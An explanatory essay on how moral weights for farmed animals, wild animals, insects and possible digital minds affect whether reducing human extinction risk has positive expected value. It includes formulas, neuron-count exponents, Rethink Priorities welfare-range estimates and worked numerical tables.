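# The Expected Value of Reducing Extinction Risk under Different Moral Weights for Animals and Digital Minds

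## What is compared when extinction risk is reduced

Reducing extinction risk means lowering the probability that humanity dies out, for example through better surveillance for engineered pandemics or agreements that make nuclear war less likely. This work protects the billions of people alive today and affects who will live after them. If humanity survives, the future will contain more people, the animals they farm, the wild animals around them, and possibly digital minds. Digital minds run on computer hardware, whether engineers copy them from a brain or design them from scratch, and they may matter morally. Whether survival is good, and how good, depends on how many of these beings there will be, how well they will live and how much each one's welfare counts.

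In 2003, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published the best-known argument for reducing extinction risk, which rests on the number of lives the future could hold. Space has enough room and energy to support a population vastly larger than Earth's for billions of years. If every good life adds value, almost all of the loss from extinction comes from the future lives it would prevent, rather than from the deaths of the present generation. Even a tiny reduction in risk then has an enormous expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For example, if survival would bring 10 trillion future lives, far fewer than in Bostrom's argument, lowering the risk of extinction by a thousandth of a percentage point would secure 100 million lives in expectation.

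This reasoning usually relies on the total view, which holds that the value of an outcome is the sum of all the welfare in it. Each new life therefore adds value if it is good and subtracts value if it is bad. Andreas Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (2023) explains that, on this view, an extra life at a given level of welfare makes the same difference however large the population already is. There are rival views, but the total view is the simplest to calculate with.

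The argument also assumes that the future is good on balance. If future lives are bad on average, the same huge numbers make survival enormously harmful. In 2011 the philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that our descendants might make the future very good, and Mogensen remarks that "might" is much weaker than "will". Brauner and Grosse-Holz reach the conclusion stated in their title, *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, but they first grant that it is not obvious, because future people could have terrible lives that they cannot escape, or could greatly harm other beings.

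### What counts as survival

The comparison is between two possible histories, one in which humanity dies out by some date and one in which it survives past that date. Both are identical up to the present, so the past does not affect the comparison. Mogensen separates this from the older question of whether the whole of history, including all its past suffering, has been worthwhile.

The date can be near, such as the end of this century. Survival until then leaves open how long humanity lasts afterwards, so the expected value of survival includes both short and long futures, each weighted by its probability.

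It is less clear which surviving world extinction should be compared with. Mogensen borrows a case from the literature on the harm of death, in which a bus kills a young woman as she steps off the kerb. If we compare her death with a world in which the bus hit her slightly less hard and she lingered for a few weeks with terrible injuries, her death seems hardly any loss, which is absurd. The sensible comparison is with a world in which the bus never hit her. Similarly, extinction by a pandemic should be compared with a world without that pandemic, not one in which it leaves a few thousand starving survivors. The method works less well for climate change, because imagining away all the warming would mean rewriting a good deal of actual history.

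An existential catastrophe, in Bostrom's definition, is either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential for a desirable future, as when a civilisation collapses and never recovers. Many catastrophes of the second kind are near-misses for extinction, so removing the cause of extinction also removes them from the comparison. Reducing extinction risk in this way is therefore close to reducing existential risk. The two still differ, because a stable tyranny that lasted a billion years might be an existential catastrophe without extinction.

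It is also unclear who counts as human. Mogensen describes a future without any human organisms but with billions of emulated minds, software descended from scans of human brains, each with a psychology and a virtual body much like ours. Many people would hesitate to group this outcome with extinction. Who counts depends on why one cares about survival. Someone who wants to conserve humanity as something valuable will ask how closely the descendants resemble present people, and may exclude very alien ones. Someone who cares about the values that govern the future will accept strange bodies and minds, provided the changes came about for the right reasons. Such cases arise less often when the chosen date is nearer.

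On the total view, the emulations' welfare counts the same whether or not we call them human. The label only determines whether a world of emulations counts as human survival or as something that may follow human extinction. In the second case, extinction may not leave an empty world.

The comparison includes animals both in futures where humans survive and in futures where they go extinct. The value of each future depends on what happens to every being that matters morally. Human extinction need not end all sentient life. Mogensen notes that an engineered pandemic would probably spare animals only distantly related to us, because pathogens cross less easily between genetically distant species.

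### The formula

Let *p* be the probability that humanity survives, V(survival) the expected value of the future if it does, and V(extinction) the expected value if it does not. The expected value of the future as a whole is

*p* × V(survival) + (1 − *p*) × V(extinction).

Now lower the risk of extinction by a small amount Δ*p*. The first term grows by Δ*p* × V(survival) and the second shrinks by Δ*p* × V(extinction), so that

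value of lowering the risk by Δ*p* = Δ*p* × [V(survival) − V(extinction)].

The sign of the result depends only on the term in brackets. *Formalizing Extinction Risk Reduction vs. Longtermism*, a short online post, states that reducing the risk does harm in expectation whenever a future with survival has a lower expected value than one without it. The post treats the two values as fixed while the probability of extinction changes, but in practice, work that prevents a pandemic or a war may also change what kind of society survives.

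Writers often set V(extinction) at zero, which leaves only the value of survival to estimate. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) gives total extinction the value 0 and the best feasible futures the value 1. The value of the long-run future is then roughly the chance of surviving times the expected quality of the future given survival, where "surviving" means avoiding any outcome of nearly zero value. The paper explicitly assumes that this quality is positive. In *Introducing Better Futures*, William MacAskill (2025) illustrates the model with an 80% chance of surviving and a future 10% as good as the best feasible one. Eliminating the remaining 20% risk would gain 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the best feasible value. If the quality of the future were minus 10% instead, eliminating that risk would lose 2%.

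Reducing extinction risk only makes a difference in worlds that would otherwise have died out, and V(survival) in those worlds may differ from the average. In Forethought's example, the world is equally likely to be well run, with a quality of 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with a quality of 1% and a 38% risk. The average quality is 10%. But if someone has just averted a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run, and the expected quality is only 1.9%, so the rescue is worth about a fifth of what the simple average suggests. Forethought also describes a correlation that would push the other way, but considers it weaker and calls the matter debatable.

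### Welfare, moral status and moral weight

On the total view each value in the bracket is a sum over groups of beings, and every group contributes

life-years × moral weight × average welfare level.

Life-years are the number of beings multiplied by their average lifespan. The welfare level is how good or bad a life is for the one who lives it. A convenient scale runs from −1, as badly off as that kind of being can be, through 0, which is neutral, to +1, as well off as it can be. The moral weight converts welfare on this scale into human units.

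A being has moral status, or is a moral patient, if it matters morally in its own right. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Many philosophers hold that a being has moral status exactly when it is sentient, though others disagree. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Mogensen sets out an argument that a being might have moral status without being conscious. The argument starts from the premise that anything that can be benefited or harmed deserves some concern. On one influential theory, beings benefit when they get what they want, and it is an open question whether a being could want things without being conscious. Mogensen does not quite accept the argument in this simple form but takes the possibility seriously, partly because software is easy to copy, so there could be a great many such minds. Readers who accept the argument can read "probability of sentience"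 below as "probability of moral status".

In *New Open Access Book*, Fischer describes a moral weight, very roughly, as the adjustment needed to compare the estimated impact of work for animals with that of other work. It has up to three factors. The first is the probability that the being is sentient. The second is its welfare range, the distance between the best and worst welfare it can have at a given time, relative to a human's. The third is a multiplier for those who think that equal pains count for more in beings of higher moral status. People who reject such a hierarchy set the multiplier at 1.

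Rethink Priorities' *An Introduction to the Moral Weight Project* illustrates the conversion with hypothetical numbers. It assumes that the human welfare range is 100 units and a chicken's is 10, running from −5 to +5. A hen in a conventional cage is half as badly off as she could be, at −2.5, and a hen in an aviary is a quarter as badly off as she could be, at −1.25. Moving from the cage to the aviary therefore gains a hen 1.25 units per year, which Rethink Priorities equates with 0.0125 years of healthy human life. The gain is divided by 100 because the usual measure of human health allows no state worse than death, so the whole human range lies above zero. If the human range instead ran from −50 to +50, a healthy year would be worth 50 units and the hen's gain would double to 0.025 years, even though the width of both ranges would be unchanged.

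### What a weight can and cannot change

A moral weight is never negative, because neither the probability that a being is sentient nor the distance between its best and worst possible welfare can fall below zero. A negative weight would mean that a being's agony made the world better. Weights can therefore enlarge, shrink or remove a group's contribution to the total, but they cannot change its sign. If every group's contribution has the same sign, no set of weights will reverse the total. Weights determine whether survival is good only when some groups' contributions are positive and others' are negative. In that case, only the ratios between the weights matter, because doubling every weight doubles the total without changing its sign.

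This rule applies only to groups whose members share one weight, and "animals" is often too broad. If the group includes cattle with good lives and insects with bad ones, a higher weight for insects can make the combined figure negative, so one has to split the group before applying the rule.

The welfare of animals or digital minds counts in favour of reducing extinction risk if its total would be higher with human survival than with extinction, even if it would be negative in both cases. Suppose that wild animals have bad lives and that human civilisation reduces their number. Human survival would then mean fewer bad lives, and giving wild animals more moral weight would strengthen the case for reducing extinction risk.

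### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, extinction leaves a world of zero value. If humanity survives, there will be 1 unit of human life with an average welfare of +0.5 and 10 units of animal life with an average welfare of −0.1. With a moral weight of 1 for humans and *w* for animals, humans contribute +0.5 and animals contribute −*w*, for a total of 0.5 − *w*.

At a weight of 0.2 the total is +0.3, and lowering extinction risk by one percentage point is worth +0.003. At 0.8 the total is −0.3 and the same reduction is worth −0.003. The sign changes at *w* = 0.5. Two people who agree on how humans and animals will live could therefore still disagree about whether to prevent extinction, because they use different weights.

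The sign of the result also depends on moral weights in a fuller model by Brauner and Grosse-Holz, which extrapolates today's humans, farmed animals and wild animals into a future of space settlement. The value was positive when each being's weight was proportional to its number of neurons, but negative when the weight was proportional to the square root of that number, which narrows the gap between people and small animals. Brauner and Grosse-Holz have low confidence in the model's other assumptions and say that changing those could flip the sign again.

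The example can also include digital minds with 1,000 units of life, a 10% chance that they are sentient, and a welfare range equal to a human's, so their weight is 0.1. If their average welfare is +0.1, they contribute 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = +10, and if it is −0.1, they contribute −10.

| Animal weight *w* | Humans and animals only | With good digital lives | With bad digital lives |
|---|---|---|---|
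| 0.2 | +0.3 | +10.3 | −9.7 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +10 | −10 |
| 0.8 | −0.3 | +9.7 | −10.3 |

Once digital minds are included, the weight given to animals barely matters. If digital lives are good, that weight would have to exceed 10.5 to make survival bad, and if they are bad, no animal weight makes survival good. Digital minds dominate the result, meaning that their expected contribution is larger in size than those of all the other groups combined. Doubt about their sentience does little to change this when the numbers are so lopsided. At an animal weight of 0.2, a 0.3% chance that digital minds are sentient is enough for bad digital lives to cancel the whole value of survival.

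Doubt about whether digital minds would have good lives has a much larger effect, because possible gains and losses partly offset each other in an expected value. Suppose there is a 55% chance that their average welfare is +0.1 and a 45% chance that it is −0.1. Their expected welfare is then +0.01, and their contribution drops from 10 to 1. The total becomes 1.5 − *w*, so the weight of animals can again make it negative, but now only if it exceeds 1.5. This calculation treats sentience and welfare as independent. If the designs most likely to be sentient were also the most likely to suffer, the expected contribution would be lower and could be negative.

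## How much an animal's welfare counts

A farmed hen's moral weight is the product of the probability that she is sentient, her welfare range if she is, and her status multiplier. *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, a set of tables of Rethink Priorities' data, puts the probability at 0.876 on average. If a sentient hen's welfare range is 0.4 of a human's and her status multiplier is 1, her weight is 0.876 × 0.4 × 1, or about 0.35. If she spends a year half as badly off as a hen can be, her welfare level is −0.5 and she contributes about −0.18 to the total. A status multiplier of 0.5 would halve her weight and her contribution.

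In the same data, the average probability of sentience is 0.925 for pigs, 0.453 for carp and 0.294 for black soldier flies, whose larvae farmers raise for feed. These estimates are uncertain (the 90% interval for carp runs from 0.08 to 0.91), but the difference between the pig and fly averages changes an animal's weight by a factor of only about three. Estimates of an insect's welfare range differ by a factor of tens of thousands depending on the method, so most of the disagreement about animals' weights is about welfare range.

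### Equal pains and unequal status

Many writers on animal ethics set the status multiplier at 1, holding that like interests deserve equal consideration, whoever has them. Peter Singer is the best-known defender of this principle, and Selter's review of Shelly Kagan's *How to Count Animals, More or Less* also connects it with Tom Regan. On this view, if a mouse and a man have headaches of the same intensity and length, the two headaches are equally bad. The argument is that a pain is bad because of how it feels, whatever the sufferer's species or talents.

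Kagan calls this position unitarianism. It leaves open how intense a mouse's headaches can be, so it does not imply that a mouse counts as much as a human. Tatjana Višak goes further in *Capacity for Welfare Across Species*, which Faria reviewed in 2024. Višak holds that all sentient species have the same capacity for welfare, so a mouse with the best life possible for a mouse is as well off as a human with the best life possible for a human. Every sentient animal would then have a welfare range of 1. Only doubt about sentience would lower an insect's weight, and a black soldier fly would have a weight of 0.294.

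In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, Kagan rejects unitarianism and argues that animals count morally but have a lower status than people. Sebo (2019) notes that this matches the common-sense view that people count more than animals and some animals count more than others. Kagan bases status on mental abilities rather than species, which is why a review in *Philosophy in Review* (2019) distinguishes the view from speciesism. A status multiplier of 0.1 would cut the hen's weight from 0.35 to 0.035, even if we knew exactly how much she felt.

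Kagan's view fits what most people believe, but those beliefs are also much of the evidence for it. Sebo disagrees with Kagan's conclusions because he disagrees with the method, which relies heavily on intuitions about cases. Human intuitions about the importance of humans are not neutral. In a 2020 review essay, van der Deijl rejects two of Kagan's central premises, including the premise that moral standing is based on agency.

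Another objection is that the multiplier counts the same thing twice. Delon accepts that we may owe more to animals with a greater capacity for welfare, but denies that this capacity can also determine how much their interests count. Suppose a hen has a welfare range of 0.4 because her mind is simpler, and someone sets her status at 0.4 for the same reason. Her weight, if she is sentient, is then 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, although she has only one deficit. This objection succeeds against anyone who derives status from capacity for welfare. It is weaker if status rests on something else, such as the ability to plan a life, since that need not affect how much a headache hurts. A defender of graded status would then have to explain why an equally intense headache matters more in a being that can plan.

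### Counting neurons

The simplest way to estimate an animal's welfare range is to divide its neuron count by a human's. *Vertebrate neuron counts* (2023), a background document for MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, supports this method on the grounds that intelligence may be a reasonable proxy for how much moral concern an animal merits, and neuron count is the best available proxy for intelligence. A human has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken about 221 million, so a chicken's welfare range would be 0.26% of a human's.

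In *What Neuron Counts Can and Can't Tell Us about Moral Weight*, a report for Rethink Priorities, Shriver lists reasons to use neuron counts to estimate moral weight. The counts are numerical, researchers can in principle measure them, they correlate to some extent with abilities that may matter morally, and using them is better than ignoring animals altogether. There is also a theoretical argument that to feel pain, an animal probably needs some representation of its body, some way to register intensity and some link to behaviour, all of which take processing power. But this shows only that sentience needs a minimum number of neurons, not that pain becomes more intense with every neuron above the minimum.

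The evidence for that stronger claim is weak. Shriver found no straightforward empirical evidence that differences in neuron count reliably predict the capacities relevant to welfare. Brobin (2026), in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, adds that many human neurons may be used for tasks such as mathematics and have nothing to do with feeling, and that neurons differ in size, firing rate and number of connections. Wiring also matters, since a tank of randomly connected neurons could contain more neurons than a human brain and feel nothing. Even so, *Why Neuron Counts Shouldn't Be Used as Proxies for Moral Weight*, which summarises Shriver's report, recommends keeping neuron counts as one factor in a wider score.

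### The square root and other powers

A common compromise is to raise the ratio of neurons to some power. If an animal has *n* neurons, its welfare range relative to a human's is

(*n* / 86 billion)^*a*.

With *a* = 1, an animal's range is proportional to its neuron count. With *a* = 0.5, it is proportional to the square root of neuron count, and with *a* = 0, every animal has the human range. An insect with 100,000 neurons has about 0.0000012 times as many as a human (100,000 / 86,000,000,000). Its range is therefore roughly one millionth of a human's with *a* = 1, and about one thousandth (0.0011) with *a* = 0.5.

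Grilo (2025), in *Total number of neurons and welfare of animal populations*, considers exponents from 0 to 2 and takes 0.5 as a best guess. The table below applies three of these exponents to Grilo's neuron counts for larger animals and to the insect's 100,000 neurons.

| Animal | Neurons | *a* = 0.188 | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | 3 billion | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.035 |
| Chicken | 221 million | 0.33 | 0.051 | 0.0026 |
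| Fish | 10 million | 0.18 | 0.011 | 0.00012 |
| Insect | 100,000 | 0.077 | 0.0011 | 0.0000012 |

The smaller the animal, the more the exponent matters. Going from the square root to the plain count divides the cow's range by 5, the chicken's by 20 and the insect's by more than 900. The exponent acts on the ratio between the two brains, and the further that ratio is from 1, the more a change of exponent moves the result. Two people can therefore roughly agree about cattle and disagree a thousandfold about ants. (The fish row is shaky for another reason. Its count comes from zebrafish, which are much smaller than the carp and salmon that people farm.)

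The exponent also determines how the total range changes when many small brains replace a large one. If *k* equal brains together have as many neurons as one human brain, each has (1/*k*)^*a* of the human's range, and their ranges add up to *k*^(1−*a*) times the human's. It takes 860,000 of these insects to match a human's neurons. Their combined range equals that of one human if *a* = 1, and that of about 930 humans if *a* = 0.5.

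An exponent below 1 makes sense if extra neurons in a large brain mostly do specialised work and add little feeling. But under the square-root rule, 86 billion separate neurons would together count for more than 290,000 people, although a single neuron presumably feels nothing. The formula therefore needs a cut-off below which it assigns no weight, but nobody knows where to set it. One commenter on Grilo's article doubts that nematodes, tiny worms with about 300 neurons, have any capacity for welfare. Grilo gives them at least a 10% chance of sentience and cites experiments in which hungry worms cross noxious surroundings to reach food.

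The cut-off matters because there are so many small animals. Grilo estimates that soil ants, termites, mites, springtails and nematodes have 253 times as many neurons as all humans combined, so they outweigh us even by plain neuron count. In his calculation, humans have the largest total welfare, positive or negative, only if the exponent on neuron count is 1.25 or more. That threshold depends on a guess about how bad the animals' lives are, and on neuron counts for mites, springtails and nematodes that he took from the language model Gemini. The choice between the plain count and the square root was also enough to reverse the sign of the result in Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model of the future.

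### The welfare ranges of Rethink Priorities

Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates* assumed unitarianism and hedonism, the theory that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go well or badly. Under these assumptions, an animal's welfare range is the difference in intensity between its best and worst experiences. No instrument measures that intensity, so the project tried to estimate welfare ranges indirectly, from what animals can do.

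The researchers began with theories of what pleasure and pain are for. These feelings may signal what is good or bad for an animal, let it compare unlike options, or help it learn. On any of these theories, animals with richer emotions and more complex choices could have a wider welfare range. They then listed traits that might indicate such complexity, such as anxiety-like behaviour or the ability to stop a habit that no longer brings a reward. For Rethink Priorities' *The Welfare Range Table*, they searched the scientific literature for over 90 traits in 11 farmed species. They judged whether each species probably or possibly had each trait, and recorded "unknown" where they found no studies.

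The team used several models to turn these judgements into numbers. The simplest adds up the traits, so an animal with more of them gets a wider range. Another uses features of the nervous system, including neuron counts. The team simulated the models many times to get a distribution for each species. They also adjusted for the possibility that some animals experience more per second than humans do. Their evidence was the speed at which a flashing light begins to look steady to an animal. They gave this measure about a 40% chance of tracking the speed of experience, even under ideal conditions. Finally, they adjusted for the probability of sentience.

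The table gives the results from 2023 alongside the averages in Fischer's 2024 book.

| Animal | 5th percentile (2023) | Median (2023) | 95th percentile (2023) | Average (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 | 0.44 |
| Chicken | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 | 0.40 |
| Carp | 0 | 0.089 | 0.568 | 0.24 |
| Black soldier fly | 0 | 0.013 | 0.196 | 0.073 |

These figures already include the probability of sentience, so anyone who sets the status multiplier at 1 can use them directly as moral weights. The chicken's 0.332 compares the intensity of chicken and human experiences at a given time. It does not mean that three chickens are worth one person, because a human life lasts much longer than a chicken's. The intervals are very wide, partly because the models disagree. For example, the pig's lower bound of 0.005 comes from a model based on neuron counts.

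Rethink Priorities is more confident in broad claims than in these numbers. Assuming hedonism and sentience, it gives a 65% probability that the welfare ranges of the farmed vertebrates are within a factor of ten of the human range, and a 60% probability that those of the invertebrates are within a factor of 100 of the vertebrate ranges. Without assuming hedonism, it would reduce the animal figures by about two thirds, but not much more, because humans may have other goods in their lives.

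Fischer describes the results in *Weighing Animal Welfare* as "tentative, proof-of-concept". The book includes a model that gives every species the same welfare range as humans. The team had left this model out in 2023 because critics could have accused them of rigging the results. The book gives it a 10% weight, with 30% for the nervous-system model and 60% for the sum of traits. The estimates for carp and flies rose most, by factors of about 2.7 and 5.6. That 10% weight keeps the average range of any sentient animal at or above 0.1 times the human range, however small its brain.

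### Criticism and revision since the book

Laing (2024) argues in *Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly?* that the project repeatedly took the option that favoured animals. Its researchers were mostly sympathetic to animals, it assumed hedonism, it gave neuron counts little influence, and it scored a trait the same in a shrimp as in a human. Laing guesses that other choices could have made the median estimates 5 to 500 times lower, but does not claim that any of them was wrong.

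In reply to Laing, Fischer wrote that what matters is whether the choices were wrong. Some of the choices had also counted against animals, since the team treated missing evidence as a sign of a narrower welfare range and gave no credit for senses that humans lack, such as detecting magnetic fields. Fischer added that giving more weight to neuron counts would change little. This follows from the averaging, since giving a fifth of the weight to a model that puts an animal at zero lowers the animal's average by only a fifth.

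The model that adds up traits has a similar minimum. Brobin counts 48 behavioural traits in it. If they all count equally, an animal with only one scores about 0.02, so the model can hardly give a weight as low as one in a million to any animal that learns and avoids harm. Brobin notes that a list of 5,000 narrower abilities would probably widen the gap between humans and simpler animals, and that some traits may not affect intensity at all. Anxiety, for instance, might displace other emotions without making the worst experience worse. Multiplying traits instead of adding them would also change the results.

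Fischer accepted all of these limitations in June 2026 and called the models "toy models" that no one should trust on their own. Correcting for neglected species would raise the figures for fish and flies, while scoring traits by degree would lower some others, and it is unclear which correction would be larger. Fischer defends the models by arguing that, if only feelings matter, we should assume that animals feel about as intensely as humans until someone justifies a difference. Much of the result comes from this starting assumption, so the models are a weak independent check. Someone who starts by expecting large differences could reach much lower weights from the same literature.

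Grilo found that a neuron count raised to the power 0.188 explains about 79% of the variation in the book's estimates of welfare range. The estimates rise so slowly with neuron count that an animal needs about 209,000 times as many neurons to get ten times the welfare range. For shrimp, the book's figure is 0.08, while neuron count alone would give roughly one millionth. The correlation does not confirm that neurons produce welfare, because one of the book's models already includes neuron counts and animals with larger brains tend to have more of the listed traits.

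So far there is no other project of similar size to compare these figures with. Laing (2025), in *Do we need a new Moral Weights Project?*, called for an independent team that includes sceptics about animals' moral importance. Rethink Priorities welcomed more work, though Fischer would prefer a joint effort. It blamed its own slow progress on a lack of funding. It also conceded that the project's name is misleading, because the project estimates how intense experiences can be, and these estimates become moral weights only under contested assumptions.

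### Whether small brains can feel intense pain

All these methods infer intensity from the complexity of a brain or its behaviour. *The acuity problem* (2026) challenges that inference by distinguishing acuity, the number of levels of pain or pleasure an animal can tell apart, from range, the intensity of the most extreme level. In its hypothetical example, a man called Loïc can feel the slight discomfort of an overheated room and the worst agony, but nothing in between. He has a normal human range but very low acuity. An ant might also have a human range and low acuity, or it might have many levels of pain, all of them mild.

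Complex behaviour is evidence of acuity. Suppose an ant has only two levels of pain, with mild hunger and the fear of drowning both at level 1 and starvation at level 2. When slightly hungry, the ant may risk drowning to reach a leaf floating on a puddle, because the two feelings are equally strong. Evolution could correct this by adding a level between 1 and 2 for the fear of drowning, or by moving that fear up to level 2 and adding a more intense level 3 for starvation. Either change would make the ant behave more sensibly, but only the second would widen its range of pain.

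The same reasoning casts doubt on the opposite idea, that animals with small brains might need stronger pain to make them act in time, because they learn slowly or can tell only a few levels of pain apart. Pain only has to take priority over the animal's other motives. The article compares two simple creatures, Dolores and Mildred, who feel pain only when they are about to starve. Dolores's pain is severe and Mildred's is milder, but both put food first, so natural selection might not favour either. Severe pain could be a disadvantage if it made Dolores forget to drink or used more energy. But forgetting to drink may matter little when she is about to starve, and there is no evidence that worse feelings use more energy than subtle ones.

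*The acuity problem* shows that nobody knows how closely welfare range and complexity are linked, not that they are unrelated. Even a modest error about that link can reverse a practical choice. The article cites a 2025 calculation by Clatterbuck in which money spent on farmed insects does more good than money spent on chickens if a chicken's welfare range is less than about 8.5 times an insect's. With the neuron counts in the table above, the chicken's range is about 4 times the insect's at an exponent of 0.188 and 47 times at an exponent of 0.5. The better choice switches from insects to chickens at an exponent of about 0.28.

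## The value of survival if only humans and animals count

If nobody ever builds a sentient computer, a future in which humanity survives will contain people, the animals they farm, and wild animals. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimated the value of such a future by imagining that humanity spreads into space much as it is today. They left out digital minds for simplicity, but admitted that a civilisation able to travel between stars would probably be very different from ours. For this part of their argument, they also assumed that space stays empty if humanity dies out, so V(extinction) is zero.

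### Extending today's world into space

The estimate starts from the number of animals alive today for each living human.

| Group | Number per human |
|---|---|
| Farmed land animals | 3 to 4 |
| Farmed fish | about 13 |
| Wild vertebrates | about 10,000 |
| Insects and spiders | 100 million to 10 billion |

Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect these ratios to fall. Plant-based and lab-grown meat may become cheaper than raising animals, and people may come to care more about animals, although meat consumption per person has risen for over 50 years. Wild animal populations have been shrinking. Even if settlers took wild animals to other planets to help make those planets habitable, there would probably be fewer animals per person than on Earth now.

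They judge that the average human life is good. Most people in surveys say they are content, and when American researchers asked people about their mood during ordinary days, average happiness was 65 out of 100. But people may value a life that contains more suffering than happiness, and the misery of the worst off may be intense enough to outweigh the milder happiness of the majority.

Farmed animals probably have bad lives on average, since 93% of them live on factory farms. Experts disagree about particular species. One book that Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite rates welfare as negative for caged hens and pigs but positive for beef cattle, dairy cows and broilers (chickens raised for meat). The rating for broilers is the most disputed. Browning and Veit point out in *Longtermism and Animals* (2025) that most broilers live in windowless sheds with less than a square foot each, and that breeding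 for fast growth often leaves them lame.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz are least sure about wild animals. They think the total welfare of wild animals is negative on most views that count only welfare, and more so the more weight one gives to small animals that die young.

The model's total is positive with neuron-count weights because human happiness makes up most of it, and negative with square-root weights because wild animal suffering does. Five low-confidence inputs could reverse either result: the moral weight of insects, the average welfare of insects, the average welfare of humans, the future number of insects per human, and the probability that humanity will eventually improve wild animals' lives.

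### An example with people and insects

A smaller example shows why the weights matter so much. Suppose that humans have an average welfare of +0.5 and insects −0.1. Both levels are invented. If there are *N* insects per human and each has a moral weight of *w*, the total per human is

0.5 − 0.1 × *w* × *N*.

The total turns negative when *N* exceeds 5/*w*. The table gives this threshold for four of the weights discussed earlier. The first two weights are for an insect with 100,000 neurons, and the other two are for the black soldier fly.

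| Source of the weight | Insect's weight | Insects per human at which the total reaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron count | 0.0000012 | 4.3 million |
| Square root of neuron count | 0.0011 | 4,600 |
| Rethink Priorities, median (2023) | 0.013 | 385 |
| Fischer's book, average (2024) | 0.073 | 68 |

All four thresholds are far below today's ratio of at least 100 million insects and spiders per human. With these welfare levels, a copy of today's Earth would be bad even if animals are weighted by neuron count. Survival comes out as good only if settlers have fewer insects per person than we do, by a factor of at least 23 when weighting by neuron count and about 22,000 when weighting by its square root.

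The other uncertain inputs can matter just as much. The next table starts from 10,000 insects per human and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Total by neuron count | Total by square root |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 insects per human | +0.50 | −0.58 |
| 1,000 insects per human | +0.50 | +0.39 |
| 10 million insects per human | −0.66 | −1,078 |
| Insect welfare of −0.01 instead of −0.1 | +0.50 | +0.39 |
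| 60% chance that people raise insect welfare to +0.1 | +0.50 | +0.72 |

In the last row, the insects' expected welfare is 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.1, or +0.02. A modest chance of success is enough to turn insects from the main reason against survival into a reason for it. The neuron-count column hardly changes until the number of insects reaches the millions, so if settlers bring few insects, a rough estimate of insect welfare is enough for people who use that weight, but not for people who use the square root.

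### How far animals outnumber people

Animals may outweigh humans in total even if insects, which are hard to count and may not be sentient, are left out. Rowe's *Should Longtermists Mostly Think About Animals?* (2020) compared humans with two sets of animals, one that included insects, spiders and some zooplankton and one limited to vertebrates and cephalopods (octopuses, squid and their relatives). For each set, Rowe first gave every animal the same weight as a human, then discounted for doubt about sentience, and then added a discount for moral weight, which Rowe calls "somewhat arbitrary". In the version least favourable to animals, with no insects, both discounts and low population estimates, the animals' total weight still equals that of about 1.6 trillion humans, roughly 200 times the present human population.

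Rowe concludes that humans could come to matter more in total than animals only by settling space without them. This would require about 160 new worlds with 10 billion people each. Reaching that population would take centuries even at a steady growth rate of 1.25% a year, which Rowe considers extremely high. Someone who thinks that humans already matter more in total would have to believe that Rowe's discounted weights for animals are still 200 times too high.

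Some people weight animals by neuron count, which gives very low weights to fish, the majority of vertebrates. O'Brien (2024) puts the number of wild vertebrates at between 10 trillion and a quadrillion, possibly more. If they all had the 10 million neurons of a zebrafish, their combined weight would equal that of 1 billion to 116 billion people, or from about a seventh of humanity to nearly 15 times humanity. If weights were instead proportional to the square root of neuron count, the range would be 13 to 1,300 times humanity. Browning and Veit, who estimate that there are more than 100,000 vertebrates per human, write that animals would probably dominate by several orders of magnitude unless we gave them an extremely low weight. Weights proportional to neuron count are low enough to make that doubtful for vertebrates, but Browning and Veit find such weights unconvincing.

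Rowe's figure of 1.6 trillion also measures how much welfare the animals could have, but their actual contribution depends on how well they live. If average welfare is +0.5 for humans and −0.05 for wild vertebrates, 160 billion people would offset the animals' negative welfare, a tenth of Rowe's figure.

The argument that these numbers will stay high comes from longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is one of the main moral priorities of our time. O'Brien argues that its premises apply to animals as well as people. Suffering is equally bad whenever it happens, the future could contain enormous numbers of animals, and what people do now can affect how those animals live. O'Brien answers the objection that people may drive wild animals close to extinction by comparing it to the risk of human extinction. A 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves their expected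 number, so longtermists still count them, and the same reasoning applies to animals. For the objection to hold, humanity would also have to survive long enough to remove the animals, and their populations would have to stay low even if humanity later died out.

In *Long-term Future and Non-anthropocentric Value*, Sivula (2025) finds merit in O'Brien's core argument but criticises parts of it, and says longtermists should also consider environmental values. On the total view, however, an ecosystem matters only because it affects the welfare of beings.

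### Whether wild animals have good lives

The main reason to think that most wild lives are bad is that many species have far more offspring than can survive. Many fish and insects lay thousands of eggs, but in a stable population only two of a pair's offspring survive on average to replace their parents. The rest starve, fall ill or are eaten. O'Brien assumes, without arguing for it, that the typical wild animal has a short life with little pleasure and a painful death. He attributes this to natural selection itself, so he expects it to continue as long as animals exist, unless people intervene.

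O'Brien also gives a deliberately low estimate of the suffering involved. If 10 trillion animals die each year and each has just one minute of net suffering, the total is about 19 million years of suffering per year (O'Brien gives 18.2 million). But this estimate assumes that the average life is bad overall, and a minute of agony at the end of a long and pleasant life would not make it so.

Counting deaths can also mislead because the total view adds up welfare over time. Suppose one of every 1,000 young in a species survives and lives for 1,000 days at a welfare level of +0.5. The survivor contributes the equivalent of 500 days at the best possible welfare. If the other 999 live for one day at −1, the total is −499. If they die within an hour, they contribute only about −42 and the total is +458. If they die before they can feel anything, they contribute nothing and the total is +500. The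 numbers of births and deaths are the same in each case, so the sign depends on facts about very young animals that biologists have barely studied.

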